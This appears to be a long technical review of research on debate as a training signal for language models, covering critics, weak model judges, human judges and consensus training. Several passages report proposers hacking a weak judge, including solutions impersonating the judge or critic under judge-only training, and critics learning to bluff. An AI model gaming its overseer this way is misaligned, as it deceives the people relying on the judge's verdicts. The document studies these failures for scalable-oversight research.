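A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model, nearly all of them for rebuttals. Arcadia Alignment estimates that this costs about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, which is twice the estimated price of a 100-step run in the open-model experiment. One tree covers every combination of weak and strong optimization by the two players. The method also works on models whose weights an outside group cannot change.

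### Choosing from the inside out

Suppose a player has *N* texts, ranked so that rank *N* is the best for that player. It draws *n* of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. The text it keeps has rank *k* or lower only if every draw does, which has probability (*k*/*N*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below *k* gives:

P(keeping the text of rank *k*) = (*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

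With one draw, the player is equally likely to choose any text, so it is not optimizing. With ten draws from 50 texts, it has an 18% chance of choosing the top text and an 89% chance of choosing one of the top ten.

The calculation first ranks the critiques of each solution by how far they lower the judge's score, then uses the formula to give each critique a weight. The solution's value is the weighted average of the scores. The proposer then draws from the solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. Proposal accuracy is the total probability of keeping a correct solution. A rebuttal adds another step, in which the proposer favors the replies that raise the score most.

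Here is an invented tree with three solutions and two critiques of each. The optimized critic draws twice and keeps the better one, so the stronger critique of each solution has a weight of 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75 and the weaker one 0.25.

| Solution | Score without critic | Score after weaker critique | Score after stronger critique | Value with static critic | Value with optimized critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
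| A (correct) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| C (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

If the proposer draws three times, it keeps the top solution with probability 19/27 (70%), the middle one with probability 7/27 (26%) and the last one with probability 1/27 (4%). Without a critic, B ranks first, so accuracy is 26%, worse than the 33% from picking at random, even though the win rate rises from 67% to 89%. A static critic lowers B's value to 0.65, but B still ranks first and accuracy stays at 26%. The optimized critic relies more on the critique that damages B, which puts A first and raises accuracy to 70%.

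In this method, a critic changes accuracy only by changing how the solutions rank. If it lowered every value by the same amount, the win rate would fall and accuracy would stay the same. Optimizing the critic may also not help, because bluffs get stronger too. If the stronger critique of A had lowered A's score to 0.40, A's value would be 0.475 and B would still rank first.

### The models and the questions

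In the main test, Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic, with its hidden reasoning turned off to save money. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model with public weights. The pattern was broadly the same with two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and with two other judges with public weights.

The 28 questions came from three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied ten competitive programming problems. In ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver infers a rule from example pairs of colored grids and applies it to another grid. miniF2F-Lean requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program can mark all three kinds of answers, but the judge has to decide by reading them.

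Arcadia Alignment kept questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts, so that each pool was likely to contain both correct and wrong solutions. The critic was instructed in its prompt never to concede, even if the solution was correct.

### Results on the three tasks

When the proposer selected its solutions using the judge's score alone, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell as the number of draws increased from one to twenty, while the win rate went up. On ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

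Adding a static critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised the proposer's accuracy, as expected if it mainly exposes wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. Arcadia Alignment does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the prompts had the proposer answer objections by stating what a proof command does or what form a library theorem takes. A judge that cannot run Lean can hardly check such claims, so a confident false claim could lead it to accept a broken proof.

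On LiveCodeBench, the researchers also let the judge reason before answering, and averaged eight verdicts instead of using the word probabilities. This raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. The weak judge gained more from reading Sonnet's arguments than from thinking longer by itself.

The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The team repeated the test on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved in some but not all of 50 attempts. The trends were similar, with a larger gain from rebuttals on ARC-AGI-1.

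### Debate or more thinking

A debate with a critique and a rebuttal contains much more text than a solution alone, so the extra computation might explain the gain. To test this, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions from Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned on. The thinking budget matched the length of the longest debate transcript, and the judge again scored the solutions without a critic.

Extra thinking improved accuracy on all three tasks. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean. Adding a critic also raised accuracy on Lean, so it would have looked like a success there without this control. The tokens appear to be better used for letting the proposer work out its proof.

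That conclusion applies most directly to a developer who runs the whole procedure on every new question. In debate training, critiques cost money only during training, whereas a longer thinking budget makes every later answer more expensive. Thinking also improves the pool of solutions, while debate improves the choice among them. The comparison did not test the two together, so a critic might still help on Lean after the proposer has had time to think.

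### No detectable gain from optimizing the critic

Raising the critic from one draw to ten made almost no difference to proposal accuracy on any of the three tasks. Optimizing the rebuttal also made almost no difference. On LiveCodeBench without rebuttals, a more optimized critic had a noisy or negative effect. With rebuttals, it seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also heavily optimized, but the 95% intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling questions, solutions and critiques, were too wide to show whether the difference was real.

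Arcadia Alignment therefore calls the result inconclusive. A lightly optimized proposer can gain little from any critic. If 30% of solutions are correct, two draws include a correct one only 51% of the time, so even a perfect judge could not raise accuracy above 51%. A lightly optimized critic also has little effect, because it barely changes the order of the solutions. Heavier optimization has larger effects but makes the estimate noisier. With ten draws, ten of the 50 critiques carry 89% of the weight, so a few unusual ones can change the result.

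Adding a rebuttal had also brought accuracy close to its maximum on two of the tasks, so a better critic could have raised it only slightly.

Results varied by question, which the average does not show. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. The researchers read the critiques and found that the judge was most easily convinced by a numerical counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. Finding one was at the limit of the critic's ability, so only some critiques succeeded.

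In one of these questions, a walker starts at the center of a tree with *N* arms of *M* points each and moves at random. The program has to compute the average number of steps until the walker has visited every point. The proposer had guessed the formula *N* × *M* × (*N* × *M* + *N* − 1) because it gave the right answer, 20, in the sample case of two arms with two points each. One critique tried two arms with one point each, calculated 6 steps and noted that the formula also gives 6. The judge scored that debate 0.59. Another critique tried the same case, calculated 4 steps and declared the formula wrong. The judge scored that debate 0.

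Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The walker takes one step out, one step back, and then three more steps on average to reach the other arm. The formula is wrong in this case, but both critiques miscalculated, and the second one won because its incorrect answer happened to differ from the formula's.

Choosing the critique that lowers the score most can therefore reward a claimed counterexample whether or not its arithmetic is right. That helped here because the program was wrong. A similar mistake could also give a correct program a low score, which may be one reason optimizing the critic had so little effect on average.

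On one question, optimizing the critic lowered accuracy. Even the strongest critique did not include an input that broke the incorrect program. It showed the program handling two inputs correctly, then claimed that some other input would cause a failure.

### Averaging over critiques

In the tree, a static critic contributes 50 critiques of a solution. With one draw, they all have equal weight, so the solution's value is an average over all 50. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's article found that averaging the scores of additional critiques had a large effect on accuracy. Using the additional critiques to find the harshest one added very little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals.

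Some of the static critic's benefit may therefore come from a steadier score. This matters a great deal for best-of-N, because one lucky score can get a wrong solution selected. The gain from averaging might be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a lucky score causes one small update that later samples can correct. DeepMind's trainer obtained only one critique per solution when training the proposer, which makes the reward noisier but does not push it in a consistent direction.

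### DeepMind's frozen critics

Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion from actual training, that training the critic alongside the proposer is "essential". In preliminary runs they used frozen critics, which they called through an API and did not update. The proposer did about as well as in judge-only training, or worse. They give no figures for these runs and do not say which models served as critics.

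The two results conflict on whether a static critic helps, as well as on whether optimization improves a critic. In the sampling test, a static critic was clearly better than no critic on some tasks, but in DeepMind's runs it was no better. Both teams also summarize their findings more firmly than the evidence allows. Arcadia Alignment writes that most of debate's benefit comes from optimizing against a fixed critique, but its analysis could not rule out a small benefit from optimizing the critic. DeepMind bases its word "essential" on runs that it describes in a single sentence.

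### How much optimization ten draws provide

Arcadia Alignment argues that its method applies enough pressure to be informative, since win rates rose by more than 20 points and accuracy was already falling at ten draws in some settings. It also cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, in which accuracy and win rate followed a similar curve under best-of-N and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning going further along it. It admits that the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

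The selection formula limits that pressure, because ten draws can make any text at most ten times as likely as before. A trick that appears in one solution out of a thousand would appear in at most one out of a hundred. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and in DeepMind's judge-only arm nearly every solution eventually impersonated the judge or the critic. Some of Arcadia's accuracy curves with a critic were also starting to bend downward as the proposer took more draws. A static critic might therefore work against ten or twenty draws but fail against a longer training run.

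### Tricks that work on many questions

Best-of-N treats each question separately, so the proposer's selection on one question doesn't affect the next. A trained proposer, however, can learn a habit that succeeds against the same judge and critic on thousands of questions. Arcadia Alignment lists this difference among the main limitations of best-of-N. The limitation matters more because DeepMind found that learning to persuade a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics.

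Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *RLAC* how a static critic can become less useful during training. Their critic identifies either a fact in a short biography that is probably wrong or a test case that a program will probably fail. An external check then determines whether the critic is right, so it cannot win by persuading a judge, as a debate critic can.

In the programming experiment, 42.3% of the static critic's test cases exposed real errors at first, but only 33.9% did after three rounds of training. The trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. According to Wu and colleagues, the static critic kept proposing small variations on earlier tests, and the model learned to avoid them by writing simpler or shorter programs without fixing its bugs.

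The effect on final accuracy was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model scored 92.1% with the static critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems. The biographies gave a mixed result:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
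| Trained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

The static critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because the model wrote fewer facts, but the trained critic led to nearly four more correct facts per biography. So a static critic can be very useful and still train the model to avoid criticism by writing less.

This experiment supports the idea that a critic needs to keep up with the proposer, but it doesn't show that training a debate critic is worthwhile. In the experiment, an external check stops the critic from earning reward for false objections. But a debate critic can learn to bluff, which could cancel some of the benefit.

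### Better or worse static critics

A decline over time doesn't fully explain DeepMind's result, because a useful static critic should still have raised the peak accuracy before the proposer learned to evade it. The quality of the frozen critics may explain why it didn't. In the sampling test, the critic, Sonnet 4.6, was much stronger than the judge and was prompted to attack every solution. DeepMind's usual prompt allowed the critic to concede, and it often did so early in training. If the frozen critics had the same prompt, they would have kept conceding, including on wrong solutions whose errors they missed.

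Sonnet's critiques had a different weakness, because Sonnet had no hidden reasoning and had to look for errors in the text that the judge would read. Arcadia Alignment describes critiques in which Sonnet raises several false objections and withdraws them before reaching a real one, which gives the judge reason to distrust the critic. A critic that could think privately might benefit more from optimization, because there would be more good critiques to select from.

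Chance could also account for much of the disagreement. With ten LiveCodeBench questions, the average moves by 10 percentage points if one question goes from never being answered correctly to always being answered correctly. DeepMind's training comparison had many more questions, but its preliminary runs may have been few or short.

### The experiment that would decide it

Deciding the question would take one set of training runs with four arms:

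- judge-only training;
- a static critic, copied from the starting model and told to attack every solution;
- a critic that trains alongside the proposer;
- a late critic, copied from the end of an earlier debate run and then frozen.

If the static critic still matched the trained critic long after accuracy had begun to fall in the judge-only arm, the critic would not need training. If the two differed, the late critic would help explain why. If the late critic worked as well as the trained critic throughout, the critic would need skill but would not need to adapt to the proposer. If the late critic helped at first and then failed, adapting to the proposer would matter most.

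The arms should have the same judge, word limit, learning rate and number of updates to the proposer. DeepMind cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer. If a static-critic arm ran at the full rate on whole batches, its proposer might learn to hack the judge sooner for that reason alone.

The experimenter could track how often the judge accepted wrong answers on questions that the proposer kept getting wrong. If that rate rose with the static critic but not with the trained one, it would be direct evidence that the static critic was becoming easier to evade.

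The test would also need many questions. When accuracy is near 75%, each arm needs about 3,750 independent answers for a 2-point difference between two arms to be twice its standard error. It is hard to find that many good questions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a study of debates on code, logic and mathematics, reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong, and its debaters had already mastered several datasets, including ARC-AGI. The runs would also have to continue until accuracy fell in the judge-only arm, and it did not fall in the open-model experiment.

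Building sampling trees from the same starting models before training would test whether sampling predicts the effect of training. Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-N as necessary, but not sufficient, for success in training. If the trees showed no benefit from optimizing the critic but training it clearly helped, that claim would be wrong for critics, and a null result from sampling would not be a good reason to leave the critic untrained.

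## When a critique makes the judge's verdict more accurate

A critic can make a proposer more accurate only by changing the proposer's reward. If a critique doesn't help the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones, the proposer learns no more than it would from the judge alone. An experimenter can check whether critiques help by having the judge rule on the same answers with and without one. Because this test requires no training, it takes far less compute than a training run and can cover more models, but it doesn't measure how the critic and proposer would change as they learn from the verdicts.

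*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind at Google DeepMind, in which weaker models judged stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the consultant defended a randomly assigned answer, the judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed where the judge could see everything. When the debaters and consultants could choose their answers, wrong answers convinced the judge less often in debate than in consultancy.

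### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critique helps. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the colored-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In each of five pairs of models, a stronger model debated and a weaker one from the same developer judged. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

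The proposer wrote its own answer, and the critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. Both sides then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 → 0.906 | 80.8% → 91.7% | 49% → 22% |
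| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 → 0.773 | 69.7% → 80.7% | 70% → 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 → 0.833 | 80.5% → 87.9% | 61% → 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 → 0.791 | 81.9% → 83.1% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 → 0.739 | 76.4% → 77.6% | 38% → 43% |

Each arrow runs from consultancy to debate. Debate raised macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on correct and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs. The changes in the other two could be due to chance, but the test could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

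Elasky and colleagues report that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts. The last column instead divides false acceptances by the approximate number of wrong answers, which gives *F*. With the large Qwen models, the judge accepted about 95% of correct answers in both formats, so *T* − *F* rose from 0.34 to 0.62, a large improvement in the reward a proposer would receive. But each problem had only one proposed answer, so the test cannot show how well the judge separates correct and wrong answers to the same question. GRPO learns from that comparison.

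### How much depends on the judge and its prompt

Part of the gain with the large Qwen models came from a poor baseline. The judge's prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to check the program on an example of its own. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that the judge sometimes invented a failing example and rejected a correct program. They repeated the judging with a simpler prompt, and also with the 122B model as judge.

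| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |

The score with a critic hardly moved, while the score without one rose with every improvement to the judge. In the last row, the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for the original judge, so their gains run from about 7 to 16 points across the three pairs. They did not repeat the puzzles with a simpler prompt, which might shrink those gains too. However, the same simplification lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because more of its verdicts came out in an unreadable form.

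A developer could therefore get half of this critic's benefit by rewriting one prompt. The open-model experiment has the same weakness, because its team put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only ones.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them.

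The paper's error counts let us compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's. In the table below, the judge first sees only the answer, then the answer and the critic's opening statement.

| Debater and judge | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge, answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.1% | 80.0% |
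| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

After reading the critique, the judge's accuracy is within about 2 points of the critic's in every pair. The critique therefore helps a lot when the critic starts 11 to 15 points ahead and hardly at all when the two start level. All five critics solved more problems than their judges and were better at checking answers than at producing them, so neither advantage is enough to predict that a critique will help.

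The open-model experiment fits this pattern, since debate training beat judge-only training with the weak Llama judge but not when the judge was a copy of the critic.

### Checking a critique or repeating it

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' verdicts and answer a fixed list of questions about each, to find out whether the judges had checked the critiques. When judges in the three pairs that improved reached a correct verdict in a debate, they had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. The smallest Qwen judge checked in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person checked Opus's ratings, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

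One programming problem requires a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, the judge derived this bound itself and checked the case of three nodes. The smallest total there is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept 3, so the judge correctly rejected it.

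The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic noted that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which the program treated zero as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case and printed 4. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Even the judges that check may depend heavily on the critic. The forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) separately for right and wrong critics. For the large Qwen pair on code, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because the questions that critics get wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues write in the post that the judge is probably "just rubber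 stamping" much of the time. The checking rates above leave out these failures because they cover only correct verdicts.

The critic's lead over the judge may therefore explain the whole pattern, and checking may add little. The five pairs cannot settle this, because each had either both the critic's lead and the judge's checking or neither. The pairs that improved also included the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that their data support, which is as much as five pairs can justify.

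The difference would matter in training, because a judge that copies an honest critic gives good verdicts only at first. Once the critic learns that it gets more reward by objecting to everything, the judge will reject correct answers too.

### Comparing with the answer alone

Open consultancy differs slightly from judge-only training as a baseline because it adds further speeches in the proposer's defence. On the puzzles, these speeches made the judge accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. The share of all verdicts in which the Opus judge rejected a correct answer fell from 21.0% to 2.5%, while the share in which it accepted a wrong answer rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

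Compared with showing the judge only the answer, adding the critic's opening still raised macro-F1 by 14 to 19 points in the same three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. For the Opus judge, however, the gain came from accepting more correct answers. Its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for correct answers and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. It had been rejecting correct solutions that it could not work out itself, and it accepted more of them after the critic argued that they were right.

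A critic in the zero-sum training games has no incentive to agree with its opponent. One commenter on the forum post objected that a critic free to agree looks more like a "scaffolded grader" than an opponent. In their reply, Elasky and colleagues describe a reward that might let the critic agree during training. When the players disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gets any reward. They hope to train with both this reward and the ordinary zero-sum one, but have not published results for either.

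The choice of baseline also changes the results on competition mathematics, which Elasky and colleagues added in the post. With the gpt-oss models, judge accuracy was 5.0 points higher under debate than under consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.727 with the critic's opening and 0.746 after a full debate, so the critic had only undone the harm from the proposer's speeches. Of the three pairs tested on mathematics, only the large Qwen models beat the answer-only baseline, with macro-F1 rising from 0.641 to 0.709 when the judge saw the critic's opening. These results are less encouraging than those on code and puzzles, and they are the closest match to the conditions of the two reinforcement-learning experiments of 2026, which both used mathematics.

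In the three pairs that improved in the paper, the speeches after the critic's opening left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94% to 99% of problems. Neither player had learned to influence the verdict with those speeches, whereas rebuttals did help in some tests that optimized the players. One critique seems to be enough for labelling answers with untrained models.

### Does macro-F1 favor debate?

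The same commenter objected that macro-F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, so debate could score higher without the judge being any better informed. In the commenter's example, two judges guess at random, but one accepts half of the answers and the other accepts 90%. The commenter gave their F1 scores as 0.5 and 0.18.

Those numbers exaggerate the effect. If half of the answers are correct, the judge that accepts 90% has an F1 of 0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64 for correct answers and 0.1 ÷ 0.6 = 0.17 for wrong ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the balanced judge. The objection is sound because both judges are right half the time, but the balanced judge's unfair advantage is 0.10 instead of 0.32.

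The effect of balance was smaller still in the experiment. With the large Qwen models, the judge accepted 86.4% of answers in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. Elasky and colleagues calculated that random judges with these acceptance rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, so balance accounts for about 1 of the 14 points.

Plain accuracy leads to the same conclusion without this complication. It rose by 7 to 11 points in the three pairs that gained on macro-F1 and by little more than 1 point in the other two. The forum reply gives confidence intervals for the three larger gains, and all exclude zero. Debate did make these judges better informed, though the improvement is smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

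### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, compares human judges with weaker AI judges on the same debates. The team wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate.

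Among 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. After another 80 people questioned a single consultant, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than the rise within the debate group. The people who read debates started 10 points below the other group, which left them more room to improve. They finished 9 points above it, but with groups this small the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above guessing.

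Model judges gave mixed results.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are clearly larger than chance would explain. The team also wrote true or false beliefs about each topic into the judges' instructions. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but did little for the other three large models.

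The team's explanation is that the models probably knew most of these facts from their training data, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. People knew less, so they had more to learn. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' results, in which a judge became more accurate only when the critic knew more than it did. The Gemma result shows a limit to that rule, since the weakest judges may not be able to tell which of two stronger models is right.

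### What this means for training with model judges

The 2026 experiments that measured proposal accuracy all used model judges, so the human result does not directly support them. People are also unlikely to replace model judges. Kenton and colleagues point out in their blog post that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which no one can read quickly.

The mixed results for model judges are also consistent with DeepMind's finding, because the debaters in those experiments defended assigned statements about facts, while DeepMind's proposer chose its own answers to problems the judge could check. The results do show that a developer cannot assume a weaker model will judge better after reading a debate, even when the debaters are much more capable than the judge.

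Elasky and colleagues recommend testing this first on a small set of questions with known answers, by comparing the critic's accuracy with that of a judge that sees only the proposed answer. The developer would have to repeat the test throughout training. The critic in the open-model experiment might well have passed the test at the start, before it learned to mislead the judge.

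## Training on group discussion and on games with known answers

Many papers that report accuracy gains from "debate" train on agreement among copies of a model or on an answer key, rather than on a judge's verdict. Typically, the copies answer a question, read one another's solutions and revise their own, and none is rewarded for attacking another's answer. The source of the reward determines how a wrong answer can earn it, and therefore how to interpret a gain in accuracy.

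| Source of reward | Needs an answer key | How a wrong answer can earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | No | It persuades the judge |
| Agreement among copies | No | Most copies give it |
| Answer key | Yes | Only through an error in the key |

### Learning from the majority

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA). Three copies of a small model each answer a question, then read the other two solutions and answer again. The most common answer in the second round becomes the label, which splits the solutions into a majority that reached that answer and a minority that did not. The researchers tried four ways of training on this split. One of the two most successful was DPO on pairs of a majority and a minority solution to the same question.

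They trained four models separately on MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics), using 1,500 questions from each. The table shows the accuracy of a single copy answering alone on 500 other questions, before and after DPO training. This corresponds to proposal accuracy.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 7.7% → 23.5% | 23.0% → 43.9% | 5.0% → 20.9% |
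| Llama, 3 billion | 27.9% → 40.7% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 23.9% → 45.0% |
| Phi, 4 billion | 34.6% → 34.6% | 67.3% → 76.9% | 34.9% → 33.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22.9% → 46.0% | 57.9% → 77.4% | 29.7% → 51.2% |

Most of these gains are far larger than the 2.1 points by which debate beat judge-only training at DeepMind, but they are measured against an untrained model, and some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The untrained Qwen model scored 5% on MathQA, where guessing among the five choices would score about 20%, so many of its responses must have lacked a readable answer.

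### More room to answer

The likely cause is a limit of 256 tokens per response, a third of the limit in the open-model debate experiment. Samanta and colleagues also tested some of the models with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and no response was cut off.

| Model and test | Before and after, 256 tokens | Before and after, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% |
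| Qwen 2B, MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% |
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% |

Training still helped when the models had room to finish, so the limit does not explain all of the gains. On MATH, however, the gain shrank from 15 points to 6, and the untrained Qwen model with more room did better than the trained one with less room.

Samanta and colleagues estimate that 69% to 100% of the improvement came from better reasoning, and that none of the Qwen model's gain on MATH came from finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with another of their tests. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens increased the untrained model's score from 10.4% to 32.8%, while training on all three datasets increased it only to 22.6% at 256 tokens. Training also raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K by 10.8 points at 256 tokens but lowered it by 0.2 points at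 512.

The reported gain of 16.3 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also calls for caution. The Qwen model's score rose from below 1% to about 17%, but guessing among the four choices would score 25%. The model learned to give a readable answer more often, which does not necessarily mean that it got better at science.

### How agreement reinforces a shared error

Training on agreement makes common answers more common, whether or not they are correct. In the earlier counting example, the correct answer is 60 and double counting gives 70. Suppose each copy answers 70 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4. The probability that at least two of three independent copies answer 70 is:

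0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If training teaches the model to give each answer as often as the majority chose it, the model will give the wrong answer, 70, about 65% of the time after one round. Three more rounds raise this to 72%, 80% and then 90%. The share of correct answers therefore falls from 40% to 10% in four rounds, even though the copies agree more and more.

On a question where the correct answer starts at 60%, the same process raises it to 90%. On a test with 70 questions of this kind and 30 like the counting question, accuracy would rise from 54% to 66%. With further rounds, it would approach 70%, the share of questions on which the correct answer was already the more common one, but the model would almost stop giving correct answers to the other 30 questions.

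Discussion can change which answer is most common, for better or worse. One MACA transcript asks how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used four gallons to travel 100 miles. One copy of the model correctly answered 300 miles, but the other two answered 48, and 48 was still the majority answer after discussion. Training on that result would make the correct solution less likely.

Across 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority solutions were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority solutions. The majority is therefore a useful guide on average. But training also discouraged the minority solutions that were correct, and in those cases the majority was wrong, because each question has only one correct answer.

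Agreement on an answer may hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) found that the copies contradicted each other less after discussing medical questions, but their reasoning had become less similar.

### Discussion or simply more votes

A model can also train on a majority vote without any discussion. Samanta and colleagues compared the two, using the first answers for the plain vote and the second answers for MACA. These accuracies are for a single copy on MATH and come from a separate set of measurements, in which the untrained models scored higher.

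| Training | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Phi 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| Plain vote, DPO | 11.7% | 43.6% | 39.9% | 39.7% |
| Plain vote, GRPO | 27.4% | 45.5% | 45.9% | 43.5% |
| Vote after discussion, DPO | 26.1% | 52.7% | 46.7% | 53.1% |

With DPO, the vote after discussion did better for all four models, and did so on GSM8K as well. The comparison is unequal, though, because the discussion labels used six answers per question and the plain vote used three. MACA also used more compute, at 0.73 to 1.68 GPU-hours per run versus 0.075 to 0.58 for the plain vote with DPO.

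More votes could account for some of the difference. If there are two possible answers and each independent copy is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote of six, with ties broken at random, is right 68.3% of the time. Discussion among three copies would have to raise the majority's accuracy above 68.3% to be a better use of the six answers. The experiment did not include a plain vote of six, so it cannot show that discussion was better.

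Another of the team's tests suggests that training with other copies' solutions helps a model make better use of a discussion but does little for its first answer. The standard version of MACA includes those solutions in the model's prompt during training, and the researchers also trained models without them. Averaged over the four models on MATH and GSM8K, first answers were 51.5% correct with the solutions in training and 51.9% without them. Answers given after a discussion were 57.6% correct with the solutions in training and 55.3% without them.

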